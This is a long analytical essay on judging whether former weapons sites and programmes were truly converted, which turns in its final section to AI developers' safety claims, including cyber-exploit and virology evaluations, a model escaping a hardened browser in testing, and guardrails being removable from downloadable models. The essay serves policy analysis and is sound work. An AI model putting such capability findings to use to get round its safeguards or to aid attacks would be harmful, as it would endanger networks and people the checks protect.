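A secret plant could be far smaller than Fordow. On the assumptions in the table, one cascade of 174 IR-1s could enrich enough 60% uranium for a bomb in about five months. If an IR-6 does five units of work a year, one cascade of IR-6s would need less than four weeks. Destroying a large plant therefore gives limited reassurance while the enriched uranium is missing, although these figures don't mean that Iran has such a cascade running.

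In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites. It also demanded that the agency keep its information confidential. These concerns are reasonable, since an inspector's map of surviving equipment would help anyone choosing targets. But an owner that wants to hide something could raise the same concerns. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

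Under the 2015 deal, Iran kept considerable capability, which inspectors could measure closely. It has less equipment since the strikes, but nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how long it would need to make a bomb. The worst case is a few weeks for the uranium, and the best case is years.

### Stepnogorsk: removing the plant

Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan, had almost the opposite history. Its owner gave up the building and equipment, and the main question became what the staff would do. The Soviet Union built the plant in the 1980s as a reserve factory for wartime. Its fermenters were several storeys high and held 20,000 litres each, and its planners expected it to make about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year. In peacetime it did development work and was kept ready for production.

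Kazakhstan inherited the plant in 1991 and let American officials in a few years later. The first attempt to convert it, a joint venture with an American company to make medical products, failed. Such failures are common because a factory designed to make huge amounts of one deadly organism is poorly suited to making small amounts of several safe ones. The Pentagon then paid to remove the production equipment and later to demolish the main buildings.

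The dismantling probably added years to the time anyone would need to make anthrax in bulk at Stepnogorsk. It was also easy to verify, because a visitor can see without expert judgement that a row of giant fermenters has gone. But it did little about material held elsewhere. In 1988 the Soviet military had buried large amounts of badly sterilised anthrax on Vozrozhdeniye Island, its test site in the Aral Sea, and American-funded teams did not dig up and decontaminate it until 2002.

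Many of the plant's specialists moved to Russia. Gennady Lepyoshkin, who had succeeded Alibek as its director, stayed in charge during the dismantling. The directors of the two largest Biopreparat institutes in Russia also kept their jobs. Lev Sandakhchiev ran the virus institute at Koltsovo until 2005, and Nikolai Urakov led Obolensk into the 2000s.

Keeping a laboratory's director is useful because that person knows what each room contains and can persuade staff to accept foreign visitors and a new line of work. But the director also knows which specialists to call if the government decides to resume weapons work, which shortens the time needed to reassemble a team. The risk is greater at Russia's military institutes, where, according to NTI, generals who had led the weapons programme went on to direct the biodefence work.

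### Paying scientists to do something else

After the Soviet collapse, Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which paid former weapons scientists for civilian research. Teams proposed projects, the funding governments reviewed them, and the centre paid the researchers directly so that their institutes could not take the money.

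The grants also gave foreigners a reason to visit. A project officer who returned each year to check progress learned who worked in a laboratory and what equipment it used, without the arguments over site boundaries and objectives that hampered the official visits to Biopreparat. These visits could not replace inspections, because the officer had no right to check anything beyond the project.

According to NTI, the United States spent almost $800 million on biological threat reduction in the former Soviet republics between 1997 and 2009. Only about $100 million of it went to Russia, which had most of the scientists but cooperated less than the other republics.

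Few scientists seem to have left for weapons programmes. In 1999 the Pentagon estimated that about 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated, many fewer than officials had feared. Even if all of them were among the roughly 9,000 key scientists and engineers Biopreparat had employed, they made up only about 3% of that group. It is unclear how many had skills useful for weapons work or went to countries of concern. More than a dozen Russian specialists told the New York Times that Iran had contacted them, and at least five may have gone there.

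It is harder to tell how much of this was due to the grants. In a 2004 survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, about a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran or Syria. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber, who analysed the survey, found that scientists with Western grants were less willing to go. This suggests that the grants helped, although scientists who win foreign grants may also have better prospects at home. The survey also recorded only what scientists said they would consider, and saying so is much easier than moving abroad with a family.

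A grant to redirect scientists changes their work but doesn't remove their weapons knowledge. If it pays them to work on the same organisms, it may help maintain their skills. A former anthrax specialist who studies anthrax vaccines is easier to employ than one who must retrain in soil chemistry, but could also return to weapons work sooner. ISTC had good reason to accept this, since its main aim was to keep scientists from leaving the country. A programme meant to lengthen the time needed to rebuild a weapons programme at home would have favoured work further from the scientists' old field.

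### Do unused skills disappear?

People matter more when less of their skill can be learned from documents. Sociologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for skill that cannot be learned this way. It includes knowing when a culture looks wrong or how far to trust an untested calculation.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case for the importance of tacit knowledge in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Designers they interviewed at the American weapons laboratories said that computer models were not enough and that a new designer needed years of work beside experienced colleagues. They also pointed out that countries that built the bomb after the United States had found it hard, even with information from the American project. They concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the ability to make nuclear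 weapons could partly disappear. A later government would then have to reinvent the weapons, though it would have the great advantage of knowing that they work.

The American government later lost a skill in this way. It stopped making Fogbank, a classified warhead material, around 1990. When it needed more in the 2000s, engineers with the old records could not reproduce it at first. They eventually found that the original process had depended on an impurity whose importance the first workers had not understood. The episode supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, because the records left out essential knowledge. But it also shows the argument's limit, since a rich government solved the problem within a few years.

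Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extends the argument to biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that living organisms are harder to control than written procedures suggest, and that skills belong to teams, so a programme can lose them when a group breaks up. At Stepnogorsk, one of her cases, the staff inherited a proven Soviet anthrax weapon but still needed experienced people from older sites and several years of work to make their own version. If she is right, scattering a team can lengthen reconstitution time even when every member is alive and every document survives.

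Others argue that people can now buy products and services that replace much of the skill this work once required. Companies sell DNA to order, along with kits and machines for steps that once took a skilled technician weeks, and AI models may reduce the need for skill further by guiding people through the remaining steps. In 2016 a small Canadian team assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-ordered DNA fragments in about six months for roughly $100,000. This is strong evidence that a laboratory no longer needs a stored sample to obtain some viruses. It is weaker evidence that the work now takes less skill, because the team's leader had spent decades working on this family of viruses. The team also made a virus rather than a weapon, and technology has probably done less to simplify drying, storing and dispersing an agent.

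How much capability a converted site retains depends mainly on what its staff do now. Skills probably decay fastest when a team breaks up and its members take unrelated jobs, as many did after Stepnogorsk closed. They decay much more slowly in a biodefence institute that grows the same organisms, or in an isotope plant where operators practise on the same centrifuges. Salehi said in 2020 that Iran's experience with uranium had enabled it to enrich other elements, and practice with those elements would also have helped it enrich uranium.

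Age also limits what remains of the Soviet programme. A scientist who was 35 when the Soviet Union collapsed turned 70 in 2026. The number of surviving veterans therefore becomes a less useful measure of Russia's capability each year, as that capability now depends more on whether they trained successors. The most likely places for that training are the military institutes that remain closed to foreign visitors.

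## Reaching a verdict on incomplete evidence

Inspectors can rarely prove whether a former weapons site is peaceful. They usually report in set phrases, some of which sound alike but mean very different things. Governments then decide what to do.

The US government defines its terms in the U.S. Department of State's annual report to Congress, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). It uses "violation" only if it has determined that a state acted contrary to its obligations, and "compliance concern" if it has reason to suspect a breach but is unsure of the facts or the law. International inspectors have no shared glossary, but their usual wording has similar grades.

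| Wording | Example | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| "No evidence" or "no indication" | The IAEA on Iraq's nuclear programme in March 2003 | Inspectors looked and found nothing |
| "Unable to verify" or "insufficient information" | The United States on whether China eliminated its old biological weapons programme | The evidence does not settle the question |
| "Compliance concern" | The United States on Iran's toxin research | Something specific looks wrong, but the government has not reached a finding |
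| "In violation" or "non-compliance" | The United States on North Korea's biological programme | The judge has concluded that the state broke the rules |
| "All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" | The IAEA on South Africa in 2010 | Inspectors found no sign of a breach anywhere in the country |

A finding of "no indication" is only as reliable as the search behind it. "Unable to verify" describes the evidence, not the state, although it is often taken as a mild accusation. A government can receive this verdict whether it lost its records by accident or burned them to deceive inspectors.

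### The IAEA's broader conclusion

The IAEA calls the last phrase in the table its broader conclusion. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly found Iraq's declared nuclear material in order while Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium. The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. According to the U.S. Department of State, 142 states had a protocol in force by the end of 2024.

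For a state without the Additional Protocol, the IAEA normally concludes only that declared material remained in peaceful use. To reach the broader conclusion that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, it must find no sign that the state diverted declared material, misused a declared plant, or has undeclared nuclear material or activities. Its analysts combine inspection results with satellite images, trade data and environmental samples, often over several years, and they review the conclusion every year.

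This is probably the strongest favourable verdict any inspectorate gives a whole country. But inspectors still infer it from finding no evidence to the contrary. It also concerns nuclear material, so a small team that designed a bomb on computers without touching uranium might go undetected.

Unfavourable verdicts are more political. IAEA inspectors report facts, and the agency's Board of Governors votes on whether a state is in non-compliance. On 12 June 2025, the Board's 35 members all had the same inspectors' report. Nineteen voted to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, three voted against and 11 abstained.

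### How far a clean visit should move the estimate

Suppose analysts think there is a 30% chance that a country has a hidden weapons programme. A visit would find evidence 40% of the time if the programme exists, and would raise a false alarm 5% of the time if it doesn't. Allowing for false alarms, the chance of a programme after a clean visit is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]

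where *p* is the starting estimate, *d* is the chance of detecting a real programme and *a* is the false alarm rate. With these figures:

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.845 ≈ 21%

For each further visit, analysts use the previous answer as the new starting estimate. The results depend heavily on whether the host can prepare:

| Visits, all clean | Chance that each would detect a real programme | Estimate afterwards |
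|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 21% |
| Three, independent | 40% | 10% |
| One, with a prepared host | 10% | 29% |
| Three, independent, with a prepared host | 10% | 27% |

A suspicious finding is also weaker evidence when the host has prepared. It would raise the estimate from 30% to about 77% in the first case, but only to about 46% with a prepared host, so a false alarm would be slightly more likely than a real programme.

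The figures for three visits assume that the visits are independent, but often they are not. The same team may go back to the same rooms with the same instruments and hear the same rehearsed answers. In the extreme case, every visit detects the 40% of hidden programmes that are careless and none detects the 60% that are careful. A second and third visit would then detect nothing that the first had missed. If false alarms also have a lasting cause, such as natural anthrax in the soil, three clean visits would leave the estimate at 21%, the same as one.

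Inspectors learn more if they check something new each time instead of repeating the same visit. They could sample a different building, ask a supplier for its sales records, or interview a former employee who has left the country.

### Who has to prove it

If the evidence is inconclusive, the verdict may depend on which side has the burden of proof. The argument for putting the burden on the owner is that the owner keeps the records, employs the witnesses and controls access. The CWC puts part of the burden there. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice, and the inspected state must then make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate its compliance. No state has ever used this right. The Security Council was much stricter with Iraq, which had to give a full account of its weapons and could be in breach if it left something out.

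The argument for putting the burden of proof on the accuser is that nobody has records of weapons they never made. Records of real weapons also get lost in wars, and an accuser can always find another gap to ask about. If the accused must prove its innocence, a hostile government can easily create doubt.

*New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Lieutenant General Alexey Rtishchev, who argued that the list of pathogens in Ukrainian laboratories itself indicated weapons work because, he said, Ukraine's actual health problems were rubella, diphtheria and tuberculosis. By that standard, almost any country that studies a rare and dangerous disease would have to prove that it is not making a weapon.

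Western governments also ask others to take accusations on trust. FAS's *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 edition of the American report for offering little evidence. Governments have good reasons to protect their sources, but other states can't weigh evidence they haven't seen.

A fair rule would divide the burden of proof between the accuser and the owner. The accuser would have to give a specific reason for doubt that others can examine, such as a purchase that does not fit the stated business. The owner would then have to answer with something inspectors can check. If the owner did not, the verdict would be "unable to verify", and a finding of violation would still need positive evidence. The rule's weakness is that a state could destroy its records early and thoroughly and might never receive a worse verdict.

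### Iraq: missing records and missing weapons

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. In December Iraq gave them a declaration of about 12,000 pages, which left many of the old questions open. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, described one of them to the Security Council the next month. Iraq had said that it used up 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document gave the number dropped as 13,000:

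19,500 − 13,000 = 6,500 bombs unaccounted for

Those bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In February Blix warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he did not exclude the possibility. American intelligence agencies had already gone further, stating in October 2002 that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. They relied on gaps in the accounts and also on a defector's story about mobile germ factories, which turned out to be false.

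The inspectors made the same mistake. In March 2003, UNMOVIC reported a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had not been destroyed, based partly on Iraq's imports of growth medium.

In his introduction to the VERTIC yearbook, published in December 2002, Trevor Findlay wrote that senior American officials, notably Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, had belittled UNMOVIC's abilities before its inspectors entered Iraq. The inspectors later carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and a few empty chemical warheads, but no stocks of chemical or biological agent. On 7 March 2003, two weeks before the US-led invasion began, Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

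The Iraq Survey Group searched the country for more than a year and found no stockpiles. It recovered some chemical shells from before 1991, but nothing like the arsenal American agencies had described. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991. It also judged that Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild his weapons programmes after sanctions ended, and had let others doubt his disarmament partly to deter Iran.

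No outsider would have guessed one possible explanation for the missing anthrax. Rihab Taha, who had run Iraq's biological weapons work, told American interrogators that her staff had dumped some of it near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991. She said they had been too afraid of him to admit it.

A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that American analysts had in effect shifted the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have active weapons programmes. The analysts also gave clean inspections too little weight. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure that Iraq had weapons and treated the whole inspection campaign as one test, with an 80% chance of finding any weapons that existed and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The clean result should have lowered the estimate to about 65%. That estimate would still have been wrong, but it would have been a good reason to let the inspectors continue.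 An analyst who takes every clean visit as proof of hiding cannot learn from inspections.

### Sverdlovsk: a denial that nobody could test

The opposite error is to accept a false denial or leave it untested. After the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Soviet government blamed infected meat that people had eaten or handled. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory and accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but had no right under the treaty to visit the city.

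In 1988, Soviet doctors told American audiences that contaminated meat had caused the anthrax outbreak. Some scientists found this plausible, including Matthew Meselson, who later led the team that disproved it. Their view was reasonable, because livestock in the region get anthrax and people catch it from meat. But they had no test that could distinguish contaminated meat from a laboratory leak as the cause.

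In 1992, Meselson's team mapped where the victims of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak had been during the day and compared the map with old weather records. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military compound, and animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The line matched the wind direction on 2 April 1979. A cloud of spores would produce that pattern, but infected meat from scattered markets would not.

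The wind records had existed for thirteen years. During that time the Soviet programme kept growing, and NTI cites estimates that it employed about 65,000 people. Western governments were sceptical of the denial but had no agreed way to test it, so the Soviet Union could repeat it with little risk.

### Russia: an open case

In its reports from the early 2010s, the U.S. Department of State said it was unclear whether Russia had destroyed the Soviet biological programme or turned it to peaceful use. In its April 2025 report, the department used its strongest wording yet, stating that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and that the Soviet programme was "absorbed, not dismantled". Russia denies this and says that its laboratories protect public health.

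The published reasons mainly concern secrecy and the unfinished conversion. Russia has acknowledged the Soviet programme only in part and has not supplied evidence that it dismantled the key parts. In its annual forms, it has reported "nothing new to declare" about biodefence research. It has criminalised disclosing information about the old programme, and its main military biological sites remain closed. These are good grounds for saying that nobody has verified the conversion, but they do not show that anyone is making weapons there now. The department says that some of its information may appear only in secret annexes, so outsiders can't tell how strong the rest of the case is.

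The department also cites building work at Sergiyev Posad, north-east of Moscow, where the Soviet military developed viral weapons when the town was called Zagorsk. In October 2024 the Washington Post published an analysis of satellite images that found a major renovation and expansion, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet-era bioweapons lab in Russia*. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, cites the Post's count of ten new buildings with more than 250,000 square feet (about 23,000 square metres) of space. Several had features of laboratories for extremely dangerous pathogens.

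NTI's *Risky Business* describes the images as consistent with the construction of a high-containment laboratory. But defensive research on such viruses also needs high containment, and satellites cannot show which organisms are inside or how much of each the staff grow. Russian state media footage of a visit by the defence minister in January 2024 provides a little more evidence. The Geopost's *Inside A Secret, Expanding Russian Lab Site With A Bioweapons Legacy* (2024) calls it a rare glimpse inside, but, as with a guided tour, Russia chose what to film and release.

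The construction should therefore change an estimate of Russia's purpose only slightly. Suppose Russia would be 90% likely to expand this institute if it had a weapons programme, and 60% likely if it had only a defensive programme. An analyst who initially thought a weapons programme was 50% likely should raise that estimate to 60%. The images are much better evidence about capability, because a site that foreign inspectors have never entered is getting more laboratory space.

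The death of a 28-year-old laboratory technician at the Irkutsk anti-plague institute in Siberia renewed the suspicions in October 2026. She died in hospital with severe pneumonia. Early Russian reports said that she had caught plague after a test tube broke, according to Gândul's *5 concluzii după decesul suspect de la un laborator anti-ciumă din Rusia*, a Romanian summary of an Atlantic Council analysis. The state health agency then attributed her death to pneumonia of unknown origin. Homeland Security News Wire's *Reading Russia’s Silence* reports that the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz asked why the authorities had isolated nearly 200 of her contacts and tested them repeatedly if this was ordinary pneumonia.

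The United States formally asked Russia for more information, according to ABC News' *US issues formal complaint to Russia over response to suspected death* (2026). But even a confirmed case of plague would be weak evidence of weapons work. The institute publishes research on plague, so an accident with the bacterium would be evidence of poor safety in research that was already public. Mirko Himmel, a biological weapons expert at the University of Hamburg, told Euronews that people need to distinguish research on protection against infections from offensive programmes.

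The public evidence supports a verdict of "unable to verify" on whether Russia converted the Soviet programme, and it gives serious grounds for concern about Russia's present work. The American finding that Russia has a current offensive programme may well be correct, but accepting it means trusting intelligence that outsiders cannot examine. The agencies that supplied this intelligence were wrong about Iraq and largely right about the Soviet Union.

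### What follows a verdict

The more harm a response would do if the suspicion were wrong, the stronger the evidence for it should be. If missing a real programme would be four times as harmful as responding to an imaginary one, a response is justified once the chance of a programme exceeds 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. A request for another visit does little harm to an innocent state, so a much lower chance can justify it, while going to war would require a far higher one.

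Asking for more access is usually the mildest response, but the state can refuse. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. The agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal was evidence, but governments could not work out from it how much plutonium North Korea had.

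A government can find a violation and impose sanctions without an inspection. In May 2024 the United States sanctioned three Russian government bodies that it linked to chemical and biological weapons, and four companies that supported those bodies. Stricker (2026), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, wants the OPCW to inspect suspected Russian chemical weapons sites. If Russia refuses, she argues, the other OPCW members should suspend its voting rights and impose collective penalties.

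Pressure works best when the accused can do something visible to end it. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* says the United States refused to conclude new strategic arms agreements until the Soviet Union corrected a treaty violation, a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. Compliance is harder to show for a biological programme, because Russia could close one laboratory without persuading anyone that it had closed the rest.

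Governments sometimes agree to leave a question unresolved because they want something else more. In December 2015 the IAEA reported that Iran had made a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. Some of Iran's answers were incomplete, but the agency's Board closed the matter so that the nuclear deal could take effect. In return, inspectors gained much better access to Iran's current work. But the decision left them with a weak baseline, and the dispute returned after Israel seized Iran's nuclear archive in 2018.

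Military force can destroy a site without establishing what its owner was doing there. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the Board's vote in June 2025, and inspectors then lost track of the enriched uranium. After the invasion of Iraq, the Survey Group had freer access than any UN inspector before it, but looters had stripped many of the sites it needed to examine before its teams arrived.

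## What AI developers claim, and what their systems can still do

AI developers have no treaty duty to declare what their systems could do for a weapons maker or a hacker. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, notes that the OPCW cannot make a private company submit its tests for outside review. Most public evidence therefore comes from documents that developers choose to publish, such as usage policies and system cards, which report a model's abilities and risks. The reassuring claims in these documents are of five kinds:

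| Claim | What the developer controls | What remains if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons work | Its rules and contracts | Everything the model can do |
| Defensive use only | Who gets access, and on what terms | Everything, in the hands of approved users |
| Dangerous knowledge left out or removed | What the model learned | Whatever the model can still infer, look up or learn later |
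| Dangerous help blocked | Refusals, filters and access limits | Everything, behind the block |
| Risky activity paused | Its own schedule | Everything needed to resume |

Only the claim about knowledge is about what the model itself can do, so a developer could keep all its other promises while its models became more dangerous with each release.

### Rules against weapons work

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy forbids customers from using its services to develop, buy or use weapons. The policy does not change the model, so a customer who breaks it gets the same help as anyone else unless a separate filter stops them.

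Such rules can also change quickly. In January 2024 OpenAI dropped its policy's ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept its ban on weapons development. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, an American arms company, on systems that defend against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. A system for shooting down drones is a weapon by most definitions, though a defensive one, so what the remaining ban covers depends on what OpenAI counts as a weapon.

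Google's position moved further. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Afina and Mannsperger report in *Benchmark II* that the project began with a commercial image-recognition algorithm that needed no fundamental redesign, "only a redirection of purpose". Google worked on the project until its staff protested, and in 2018 it pledged not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it replaced that pledge with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should support national security. This is a serious argument for military work, but nobody can now cite Google's principles as a promise to avoid weapons.

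Anthropic's limits on the use of its Claude models led to a court case with the US government. The company had sold Claude to the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the department wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks broke down, the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on 27 February and 3 March 2026. It also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

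Two courts then ruled in opposite ways under different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her observation that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this court did not require hostile intent and accepted the government's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and people might die as a result. The courts divided over intent and capability much as governments do over converted weapons sites, with Lin basing her ruling on motive and the appeals court basing its ruling on what the product might do.

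Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

Anthropic gave up government business to keep its two limits, which is better evidence of sincerity than a published policy alone. But the limits were narrow, the company had accepted other military work, and it may have few ways to enforce the limits. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. If Anthropic has no access to that version, it may also be unable to see how officials use it.

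### The same model with different safeguards

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they share "identical model weights", the stored numbers that make up a trained model. They differ in their model safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and access limits that stop a model from giving certain help. Fable is open to the public. Mythos has looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that only certain US organisations can use it.

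Fable screens cybersecurity requests in two stages. A detector monitors the model's internal activity and passes suspicious requests to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block them. When a request is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it on most interfaces. These filters activated so consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests that the company judged Fable's performance nearly identical to Opus 4.8's and published no separate scores.

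With safeguards off, Mythos was much stronger. In one test, Anthropic gave it known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to write exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control. Mythos succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, while Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 131. An outsider who tested only Fable would mostly measure Opus 4.8, much as the visitors to Koltsovo saw only the ground floor. But unlike the hosts at Koltsovo, Anthropic published results for Mythos without safeguards, which most people cannot use.

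The biology results also cover an ability that the public version is supposed to withhold, because Anthropic had experts test an earlier copy of the model without its usual refusals. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert, the biologists gave it a median of 2. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. The company concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new one.

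OpenAI has divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one expert-led test, it escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version reviews and patches code but refuses requests such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit. Selected testers got broader access, and OpenAI planned to add more testers through Daybreak, its programme for approved security users.

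OpenAI's figures for an earlier generation show how much depends on the model's willingness to help. The company measured how often its models would carry out requests for advanced attack techniques, and published the results in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026):

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue, for most defenders | 2.0% |
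| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red, for specialists | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red, for specialists | 95.0% |

GPT-5.6-Cyber is GPT-5.6 Sol with extra training, partly to make it refuse fewer requests. Yet Sol with Daybreak Blue access scored higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber on a standard test of building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine. The public model's score of 1.5% is therefore almost no evidence of what it was able to do.

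Extra training can also add ability. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra, to some Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, 2026).

Restricting access still reduces the risk, because fewer people can use the capability. Suppose one person in 100,000 would attempt a serious attack with such help. A system open to the public with 100 million users would have about 1,000 such people, while one limited to 10,000 approved users would have about a 10% chance of having even one. But attackers have more reason than other people to apply for access or steal an approved account. If that raised their share to one in 1,000, about ten of the 10,000 users would be attackers.

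### Defensive use only

OpenAI says Daybreak puts advanced AI "into the hands of trusted defenders for authorized security work". The company checks users' identities, monitors their activity and makes them sign legal undertakings. These controls are necessary because the same exploit can test a company's own patch or break into someone else's network. Whether a use is defensive therefore depends on the user's purpose, as it does for an anthrax laboratory under the Biological Weapons Convention.

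OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a month, counting both what the models read and what they write. At Al Hakam, inspectors could compare the imported growth medium with what hospitals needed, but there is no accepted estimate of how many tokens it takes to defend a network, so NATO's total does not help to establish what it used them for.

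OpenAI also supported Crossed Swords, a 2026 exercise in which participants built AI agents for "cyber operations". The series has traditionally trained red teams, which play the attacker. Defenders need this practice, but agents that can attack a training network may also be able to attack a real one.

Repaired software is better evidence of defensive use. The EU's cybersecurity agency used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes. Anyone can check these fixes, but they are evidence only of what honest users did with their access.

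Security researchers have complained that the restrictions on Daybreak Blue are too strict and put defenders at a disadvantage to attackers, who can use downloadable models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA. If they are right, one company's limits will reduce the danger less as freely available models improve.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Filters on requests cannot prevent misuse of an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model and run it privately without them. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it said it had removed some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from their training data.

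O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about biological threats filtered out. The filter searched for suspicious terms, then used a small AI model to judge the documents it found. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and they did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

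The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by further training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, roughly the length of 2,000 books. The filtering held up against this more than ten times as well as protections added only after a model's main training. This is good evidence that leaving knowledge out is more durable than teaching a finished model to withhold it.

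But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing material from general biology. The test questions measured knowledge, which is only part of what making a weapon requires.

A filter can also remove less than its headline figure suggests. In August 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that filtering weapons-related text had cut a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, relative to chance. The score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, on questions where guessing would give 25%:

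(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The model had learned little of the material to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the filter would affect a stronger model.

Shilov and colleagues, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025), tried a method that depends less on finding every dangerous document. During training, they steered knowledge of a chosen subject into one part of the model, then deleted that part. They used this method to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. The model took seven times as many training steps to relearn biology as it did after an older method, which suppresses knowledge in a finished model. The result is promising, but a developer that wants to sell a model to hospitals could not remove all of biology.

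Cybersecurity is probably even harder to filter out, because finding a flaw to fix takes largely the same skill as finding one to exploit. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had advanced in "agentic coding and cybersecurity", and a developer could hardly filter out the cybersecurity skills without damaging the coding skills.

### Testing the worst case

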